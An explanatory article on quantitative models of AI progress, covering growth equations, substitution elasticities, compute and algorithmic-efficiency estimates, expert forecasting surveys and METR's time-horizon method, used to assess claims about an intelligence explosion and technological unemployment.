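# Quantitative models of AI progress and what they say about an intelligence explosion and technological unemployment

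## What a model of AI progress is, and the two claims it is used to judge

A model of AI progress is a set of equations that relates inputs, such as computing power and research effort, to what AI systems can do over time. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters build such models largely to judge two claims: that AI could sharply accelerate its own development, and that it could put large numbers of people out of work.

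### The two claims

AI can do AI research, so better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI, and this cycle could repeat. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use the phrase in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) to mean an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. They report that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

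Better chips or better software could drive the loop. Chips depend on factories that take years to build, but a company can use an improved AI model in its own research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed and software improvements alone produce the acceleration.

Writers disagree about how much acceleration counts as an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which AI capabilities reach infinity in a finite time, and uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour or other outside inputs. People use the related phrase "recursive self-improvement" even more loosely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems,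 noted that some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to research that runs without humans.

The second claim concerns technological unemployment, which arises when machines take over work faster than displaced people find other work. How many jobs are lost also depends on demand. If AI doubles what each worker in a car plant produces, the plant needs only half as many workers to make the same number of cars, but it needs all of them if sales double. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) contrasts health care, which richer households probably want more of, with cars and fridges, which they may not.

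Accepting or rejecting either claim requires a view of how fast AI capability grows and what makes it grow. An intelligence explosion would require AI's contribution to research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. For mass unemployment to occur, AI would have to learn to do new tasks, and employers would have to adopt it, faster than workers can move to other work.

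### Brundage's proposal

In the mid-2010s, people on all sides of these debates mostly left that view unstated. In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, argued that theories of AI progress rarely contained enough detail for anyone to test their assumptions or extrapolate from them, although forecasters did both with some success for other technologies. He posted the paper in December 2015, and it came out the following year.

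Brundage's remedy was a dynamic model with stated inputs. A dynamic model includes time, or the effort that goes into research, so a forecaster can run it forward and later compare its output with events. A benchmark score is static because it records what a system can do today. The inputs Brundage wanted included computer hardware, the quantity and quality of human research, the availability of data, and the amount of hand-tuning a system needs before it performs well. Hardware affects progress in several ways. For example, faster chips improve the performance of existing algorithms and let researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms sooner.

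Brundage's paper lists the parts of the model and argues for assembling them, but Brundage did not go on to build it. The argument rests partly on earlier reviews, which found that quantitative technology forecasts generally did better than qualitative ones. Brundage also thought a model could be useful without giving dates, because a plausible order in which tasks become easy to automate would help a policymaker.

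The simplest dynamic model is a trend line. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the top human player in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Chess had an accepted numerical scale, which AI in general lacks. A line through past ratings also cannot show what would have happened if chips had stopped improving, because that requires a model that includes the causes of progress.

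No single model suits both claims. To judge the claim about an intelligence explosion, a modeller has to track AI's ability to do AI research and work out whether gains there feed back strongly enough to cause one. To judge the claim about unemployment, the modeller has to track many kinds of work, along with costs and what customers will accept. Either outcome could happen without the other. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while the abilities that matter to the wider economy lag behind. AI that improved at a steady pace could still displace many workers.

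### Growth rates and growth curves

A growth rate is the change in a quantity over some period, as a proportion of its level. For fast-growing quantities, the doubling time is easier to picture. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year, so it doubles every seven months. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln G, where G is the yearly growth factor. A quantity that grows tenfold a year doubles every 3.6 months.

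Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same. The models in this field ask whether it will shrink or stretch, and one equation covers the main cases. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, presents it as the standard starting point. Let A be the level of AI capability, k a constant that sets the pace, and p a power:

dA/dt = k·Aᵖ

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. When p is 1, speed is proportional to level and growth is exponential. When p is 0, A climbs in a straight line. Between 0 and 1, A keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last, and above 1 each doubling takes less time. With k set to 1 and A starting at 1, the level passes each mark after the following number of years:

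| Level of A | p = ½ (slowing) | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 2 (accelerating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 3.66 | 2.08 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 6.00 | 2.77 | 0.94 |

In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single year and the curve turns vertical. Mathematicians call this point a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Something missing from the equation must take over before that date. Ord also gives examples of growth that outruns every exponential but never turns vertical.

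Chan and colleagues consider a milder case, using estimates from AI itself. They assume that AI has taken over all AI research, that nothing else slows progress, and that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. By their estimates, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. Nine doublings take about 17 months, compared with 40 if the pace stayed constant, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

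Real growth eventually meets limits. The usual equation for levelling off is dA/dt = k·A·(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, A grows at 99% of its unrestricted rate; at half the ceiling, it grows at half that rate; and at the ceiling, it stops growing. Plotted over time, A follows an S-curve whose early stretch looks almost exactly like an exponential, so the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. An accelerating curve can also flatten out, perhaps after an enormous increase in capability.

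### Compute and effective compute

Many models of AI progress use computing power, or compute, as the main input. AI companies use training compute to create AI models, inference compute to run them, and experimental compute to run trials that help researchers find out what works. Shortages of each pose different problems. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, Tadepalli (2026) models only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and says the results do not settle whether too little training or experimental compute could prevent an explosion.

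Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of AI performance that a fixed amount of compute yields. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so efficiency doubles when the compute needed halves. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, the training compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text had fallen by a factor of 700, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months.

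Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that doubles its chips and triples its efficiency has six times the effective compute. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips stays fixed and all the growth in effective compute comes from efficiency. If a new method halves the inference compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same data centre can run twice as many.

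The multiplication is convenient but rough, because it treats better algorithms and more chips as interchangeable. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose gains are large when training compute is plentiful but fairly small when it is scarce. Some of the measured rise in efficiency may therefore be due to the growth in chips over the same period, and efficiency might rise more slowly if that growth stopped.

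### Elasticity

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If the pace of discovery has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to the number of researchers, 1% more researchers lead to about 0.5% more discoveries a year. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by about 1.41, and doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The power p in the growth equation is also an elasticity, because a 1% higher level of A raises the speed of progress by about p%. If nothing else changes, the percentage growth rate of A falls over time when p is below 1 and rises when p is above 1.

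The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage by which a producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so a company with ten buses and one driver can run only one bus. At very high values, either input can replace the other. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits total output.

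Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call this the case of "weak links" and build their account of the American economy on it. They combine the output of many tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into a total:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ below 1, the exponent inside the bracket is negative, so a task with infinite output adds nothing to the sum. If every task but one had infinite output, the total would equal the output of the remaining task. Computers provide some evidence that the economy behaves like this. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the price of computing fell faster than its use grew, so the share of American business income that goes to computing equipment has dropped from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

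The tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit how much automation can shorten a project. Suppose a research project has ten steps that each take the staff a day. If AI does nine of them instantly, the project still takes one day, and only speeding up the tenth step can shorten it further. In general, automating tasks that used to take a fraction f of the total time speeds up a project by a factor of at most 1/(1−f), which is known as Amdahl's law. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies this law to a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

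The formula 1/(1−f) belongs to the strict case, σ = 0. Where extra output from automated tasks can partly make up for scarce human work, the ceiling rises to (1/(1−f)) raised to the power 1/(1−σ). Jones and Tonetti assume a σ of 0.3 for the economy as a whole, while Tadepalli uses 0.61 for AI research. The greatest possible speed-up depends heavily on that choice:

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
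|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 720 times | about 134,000 times |

All these figures assume unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, so actual gains would be smaller. The first column still helps to explain why Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects faster economic growth only once AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. Halfway to full automation, the gain is at most a doubling, whereas going from 90% to 99% raises the strict ceiling tenfold. At 100% this ceiling disappears, though other limits may remain.

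## Why informal theories of AI progress are hard to test

A theory is easy to test when its supporters say in advance what would count against it. The best-known theories of an intelligence explosion came from careful writers, but few of these writers did this, and most later developments in AI are compatible with their theories.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

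Good's argument does not determine how much better the second machine would be or how long it would take to design. If each machine took twenty years to design a successor 1% better than itself, all of Good's premises would hold, but nobody would call the result an explosion. Good also gave no unit of intelligence, so "1% better" has no agreed meaning.

Good made one dated prediction, that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did. This counts against his timing but not against his argument for an intelligence explosion, which concerns only what happens after such a machine is built. For the same reason, a supporter can answer any period of slow progress by pointing out that AI is not ultraintelligent yet.

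### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom went a step further in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), with a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort, by people or by the system itself, that goes into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. The formula distinguishes these two things, which Good did not, and shows that the outcome depends on which grows faster. Suppose AI does all the design work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, linearly if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, and faster than exponentially if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises.

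Brundage thought that others could extend the formula, but noted that work of this kind often starts from an AI that already has human-level abilities in some domains. More fundamentally, none of the formula's three terms has an accepted measure. If progress halves while effort stays the same, an observer can always conclude that recalcitrance has doubled. Because this kind of adjustment can explain any history of AI, no history can contradict the formula.

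Physicists also define electrical resistance by division, as voltage over current. But Ohm's law is testable, because the resistance of a metal wire measured at one voltage predicts the current at another. Bostrom's formula would become testable in a similar way if someone measured recalcitrance over one period and used it to predict progress in the next. Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low at certain stages, but he didn't give a number that later events could prove wrong.

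### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the speed of an intelligence explosion on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve itself far beyond the rest of the world in weeks or hours. Hanson expected many organisations to share and trade their improvements, so that growth would speed up across the economy without one project leaving everyone else behind. He cited earlier jumps in economic growth, after the arrival of farming and of industry. Yudkowsky's evidence was human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain had enormous effects.

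Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had worked out how large an improvement in a single system would favour one view over the other. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind released results for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games and overtook its predecessors within days. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for sudden, local jumps. Hanson replied that it showed little about AI in general. Both could keep their theories because each could decide afterwards how much a board game mattered.

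By then Yudkowsky had already proposed a remedy. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identifies the central unknown as the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much extra thinking ability comes from using existing ability to build better minds. Yudkowsky suggested that each side write its view as a curve of these returns and state which curves the historical record rules out. That record included human evolution, the growth of computing power and the strength of chess programs over time.

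### One theory, three outcomes

A single number can add a lot to an informal theory. Hanson and Yudkowsky could probably both have accepted the theory that better AI does better AI research, which leads to better AI again. Suppose we measure capability in points, each round of this loop takes a year, and the first round adds 10 points. The theory doesn't specify the ratio of each gain to the one before it, which we can call q. If q is the same in every round, the total gain after n rounds is 10 × (qⁿ − 1)/(q − 1), or 10n when q is 1.

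| Total points gained after | q = 0.5 (stalled) | q = 1 (slow) | q = 1.5 (fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 years | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 years | 17.5 | 30 | 47.5 |
| 5 years | 19.4 | 50 | 132 |
| 10 years | just under 20 | 100 | 1,133 |

Better AI produces better AI in all three columns. In the first column, the gains shrink so quickly that the total never reaches 20 points. In the last column, progress in the tenth year is 38 times progress in the first year. A supporter of the verbal theory could cite any of these outcomes as evidence for it.

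If the supporter adds that q is at least 1, a gain of only 5 points in the second year would refute the theory. In the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission sets off fewer than one more on average and grows if it sets off more than one. Nobody had measured q for AI, whereas physicists had measured the corresponding number for fission before the first reactor ran.

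Adding a number helps only if people agree on the scale and keep track of other changes. A company that doubled its chips in the second year might gain 12 points even with q below 1. If the gain were 5, a supporter could still say that the loop starts only above some threshold of ability. That may be true, but the revised theory rules out no more than the original until someone gives the threshold a value.

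### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Vague terms cause trouble even among people watching the same company. In METR's July 2026 note on the loose use of "recursive self-improvement", two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compare how different people use the term. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk use it for any feedback, while Favaro and Clark, of Anthropic, use it only for improvement that runs without people. Another AI researcher, Nathan Lambert, requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

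If a company's coding assistants make its researchers 20% more productive, but progress remains exponential and people still direct the work, recursive self-improvement has begun by the first meaning but not by the other two. The economists therefore stopped using the phrase as a technical term and now ask instead how strong the feedback is.

### What experts expect

Expert surveys supply dates and probabilities, but most ask about a yes-or-no milestone such as "human-level AI". Brundage objected that AI already far exceeded people at some tasks while falling short at others. AI could also put people out of work without matching them at everything. Without a scale for measuring progress, like the ratings of chess programs, one person can expect the milestone in 2040 and another in 2090 without either having to say what should be different in 2030.

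A series of surveys that the research project AI Impacts began in 2016 shows how much answers depend on wording. For the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, 15% of those contacted. To limit bias, the organisers left risk out of the invitation, paid respondents, and assigned versions of each question at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method.

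One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Grace and colleagues give these years for a 50% chance:

| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
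|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far apart. Only people given the task question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, people given the occupation question had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Some may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, despite the instruction not to. Because of the gap, someone who wants expert support for a forecast of full automation can choose a date in the 2040s or one in the next century.

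A subtler change of wording also affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed future years, and their combined answer implied a 50% chance in 34 years. A model that used these forecasts as an input would give different results depending on the wording.

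The answers about an intelligence explosion barely changed between 2016 and 2023. Respondents read an argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent rated the chance that this argument was broadly correct as "about even". In all three rounds, the median respondent also put the chance of progress speeding up dramatically at 20% within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and at 80% within thirty years. Between about 200 and 400 people answered each of these questions in each round.

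In the year before the 2023 survey, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the same community brought its date for the "every task" milestone forward by 13 years, so its stable answers on the explosion question may not reflect settled judgement. A simpler explanation is that none of that year's events bore on the question, which concerned only what would happen once AI did nearly all research. Respondents also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, 12% of respondents called the argument "quite likely" to be correct and 26% called it "quite unlikely", with the rest spread fairly evenly in between.

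AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and called the results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a standing panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The definition required a commercial AI system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050.

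Even this definition ultimately depends on opinion, because the milestone counts as reached once more than half the panel agree that AGI exists. A footnote to the same results defines AGI differently, as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

Forecasts about what a panel will say are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, without qualification. After criticism, it restored the original question's meaning, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert thought that 23% of panellists would say the rapid scenario best matched events. A person could give that answer while being almost certain that rapid progress would not happen.

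In interviews, researchers can explain the reasoning behind their forecasts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that AI could start to improve itself recursively but disagreed about when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. This split could come from differences in knowledge, incentives or what people mean by "explosive", and a verbal theory gives no way to tell which.

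### The record of past predictions

People have long put dates on their predictions about AI, so we can check how the earlier ones fared. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third of the predictors said it was 15 to 25 years away. The predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates were still in the future, which suggests that forecasters had learned little from the failures.

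Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that the published data did not separate experts from non-experts, and that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person arrived at a prediction. They agreed with her. The clustering at 15 to 25 years is still a reason for caution, but the study does not show that expertise is useless for predicting AI.

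Brundage hoped that models would do better. He relied partly on a 2012 review by Mullins for the Tauri Group, an American analysis firm, which found in favour of quantitative forecasts. He also cited a 2014 paper by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that predictions about AI do better when they rest on a model than on intuition.

This is weak evidence for the kind of model Brundage wanted. Mullins reviewed past forecasts across many technologies, and the forecasters had chosen their own methods. People tend to use quantitative methods when a technology already has a regular, well-measured trend, which makes it easier to forecast by any method. Mullins also found that short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones, so if the quantitative forecasts tended to be shorter-range, that explains some of their advantage. The 2014 paper can illustrate a general rule but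 not establish one, because it relies on five hand-picked famous cases, one of which, John Searle's "Chinese room", is a philosophical argument about whether a computer could understand anything.

### Numbers without a model

Forecasters can also predict a number, such as a benchmark score, using judgement rather than a numerical model, and some have done so fairly well. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue growth.

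Other forecasts proved wrong within months, and the errors were easy to see because the forecasts were stated as numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's questions, which change over time. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would be those that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before that survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

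Accurate benchmark forecasts cannot show whose theory of AI is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well at predicting 2025. They could agree on the scores because many of them disagreed instead about how much a high score indicates progress towards AI that can do everything. METR had the same problem with measurements of AI's ability to do AI research. Experts disagreed so much about what the results implied that METR ran a pilot survey, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), in which 8 specialists and 10 forecasters with strong track records predicted how far progress would speed up if AI reached certain scores. Anyone who builds a quantitative model has to write the link between scores and progress as an equation,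 which other people can then dispute.

### False precision

An equation can make a guess look like a measurement. In the example above, 50 rounds add about 185 points in total if q is 0.95 and about 2,090 if q is 1.05. If nobody can measure q to within 5%, a forecast of 2,090 points is falsely precise, even if the arithmetic is correct. A modeller may also leave out whatever is hard to quantify, and readers of a long calculation may not notice the omission.

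Even without equations, someone who confidently expects an explosion is in effect assuming that q is above 1, and someone who expects progress to fizzle out is assuming that it is below 1. AI Impacts similarly argues that a government deciding whether to hurry or restrain a technology is betting on some view of the future, even if nobody writes it down. It adds that trustworthy quantitative models, where they exist, are better than the guesses its own surveys collect.

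The objection is therefore strongest against a forecast of a single date or growth path, and much weaker against a model that shows how the result changes with the input. Two people who run the same model can find out whether they disagree about q, about how long each round takes, or about whether the loop has the right parts. METR's note describes its own parameter estimates as "very loose", but building the model made it possible to identify the most uncertain relationship, which is how much a rise in AI's abilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and to list data that AI companies could publish to help estimate it.

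## Measuring research inputs, efficiency and capability

Estimating how strongly AI speeds up AI research requires data on the research's inputs and outputs. Outsiders can estimate the number of chips fairly well. Research effort is harder to count, and capability has no natural unit, so two modellers who use the same equation can start from very different data.

### Chips and researchers

Brundage described four links between hardware and software. Faster chips improve the performance of existing algorithms and allow more experiments. New software can make more hardware useful. In 2012, for example, Google's DistBelief system spread the training of a single network over a large cluster of machines. Better chips or better algorithms can also let a system reach the same result in less time.

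Effective compute, which multiplies chips by algorithmic efficiency, accounts for the gains in performance and speed but not for the chips used in experiments to find better algorithms. If a company discovers a better algorithm only because it had enough chips for ten thousand trial runs, part of the gain is due to those chips, but a modeller who looks only at the algorithm will count it all as software progress. Brundage cited a 2013 review by Katja Grace, who found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware in several areas of computing. Such estimates probably understate hardware's contribution.

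The growth rate of compute depends on which compute we count. According to a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that Tadepalli uses, the training compute of the largest AI models grew about 4.5-fold a year. AI companies' spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year. The compute used in a single training run can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while, because a company can devote a larger share of its chips to the run or let it last longer, but it can't keep increasing either indefinitely.

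Estimates of staff growth vary more. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold per year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and headcount at AI labs as a group grew about 2.4-fold. Across the whole sector, research and engineering staff grew by only about 23% per year. A scientist who leaves a university for OpenAI adds to the company's headcount without adding to the number of people who work on AI. Total headcount also includes sales and legal staff, and it counts a new graduate the same as a leading researcher. Brundage suggested counting research years adjusted for quality, which would require someone to judge the quality.

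Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, counted experimental compute as a research input alongside staff. With compute making up about two-thirds of research spending, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold. The higher figure makes research look less productive, because the same software progress then required more input.

### Algorithmic efficiency

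Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency from the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Companies rarely retrain old models for comparison, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it statistically in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Tadepalli reports that the training compute needed for a given accuracy at predicting text halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to yearly gains of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu, two of the same researchers, had earlier found a 2.5-fold yearly gain in image recognition, with an even wider interval.

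In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured progress more directly. They retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the scale of the largest models. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2-fold a year, which is fairly close to the 2024 estimate. But most of the gain came from changes that help more as compute grows, chiefly the switch to the transformer. Changes that help equally at any scale multiplied efficiency by only 2.6 over the eleven years, or about 9% a year.

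The 9% is probably too pessimistic as a forecast of what would happen if the number of chips stopped growing. A company that stopped adding chips today would still have an enormous stock, so new designs that help only at large scale would still help. But the company would lose the extra benefit that older innovations brought each time compute grew. Nobody has measured how much of the yearly gain would remain.

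Automated researchers use inference compute, so Tadepalli argues that a software intelligence explosion depends most on how quickly the compute needed to run a given level of ability falls. Outsiders cannot see how much compute a company uses to answer a question, so they use prices instead. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, using models anyone can download and run. Better hardware lowered the price by a factor of about 1.3 a year. They attributed a further factor of 3.2 a year to better algorithms, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

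Raw costs have fallen much faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. In an earlier Epoch AI analysis, Cottier and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

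| What it takes to reach a fixed score | Yearly improvement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues |
| Training compute, image recognition | 2.5-fold | Erdil and Besiroglu |
| Training compute, language models | 2.7-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Cost of running a model, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues |
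| Cost of running a model | 13-fold | Epoch AI |
| Price of running a model, by benchmark and score | 9-fold to 900-fold | Cottier and colleagues |

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the gap between the 3.2-fold and 13-fold figures. Prices can also fall because profit margins shrink or because companies spend more on training to make models cheaper to run. They can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is known as distillation, or train a small model for much longer than would make sense if training were the only cost. Villalobos and Atkinson, also of Epoch AI, estimated in 2023 that cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The price of an answer then falls even though training has become less efficient. A company with a fixed stock of chips could make this trade only until it ran out of training compute.

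Tadepalli combined four of these estimates into a 2.5-fold gain a year, giving half the weight to the 3.2-fold figure for running models and a sixth to each of the three training estimates. Someone who distrusted price data could reasonably choose other weights. The highest of the four estimates implies about 13 times as many doublings a year as the lowest, and this input adds more uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion would occur than any other in Tadepalli's model.

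### How METR computes a time horizon

Efficiency estimates hold ability fixed, so modellers also need to measure how ability rises. Ordinary benchmark scores work poorly over long periods because they cannot exceed 100%. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do them.

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software. The version it released in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Of these, 157 come from a collection covering programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, and five are research-engineering problems with an eight-hour limit. The other 66 are small software actions that take people less than a minute.

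METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the longer tasks. Tadepalli reports that they have about five years of relevant experience on average. They work in the same computing environment as the AI agents, with the same instructions and usually without help from AI. METR discards the failed attempts and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. If nobody succeeds, METR uses an estimate from the task's creator or someone else who knows the task well.

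Each AI agent then attempts the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that carries its latest measurements, describes how it fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve relates the chance of success, P, to the length of the task, t:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The number h is the time horizon, and b sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the ratio t/h is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. If b is 1, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would complete 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. To find the doubling time, METR fits a trend to the horizons of successive leading models plotted against their release dates.

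An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about eight hours, though the agent may finish them in minutes. The tasks are a particular selection of software work, so the horizon doesn't show that the agent could replace half of an employee's day. Turning a horizon into the share of AI research that machines can do takes further assumptions about how long research tasks are.

In METR's original data, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. When METR revised the tasks in January 2026, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the figure since 2023 was only 131 days. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had horizons of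 up to 27 hours. The longest horizon in March 2025 had been about one hour.

Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested on coding and optimisation. They do worse on tasks that depend on judgement, although they are improving there too. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

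### Why horizons are getting harder to measure

METR can estimate an agent's horizon precisely only if the agent fails a fair number of tasks. Once a model passes nearly everything, its curve could cross 50% almost anywhere beyond the longest tasks. Cotra (2026) gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, which amounts to about 13 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months.

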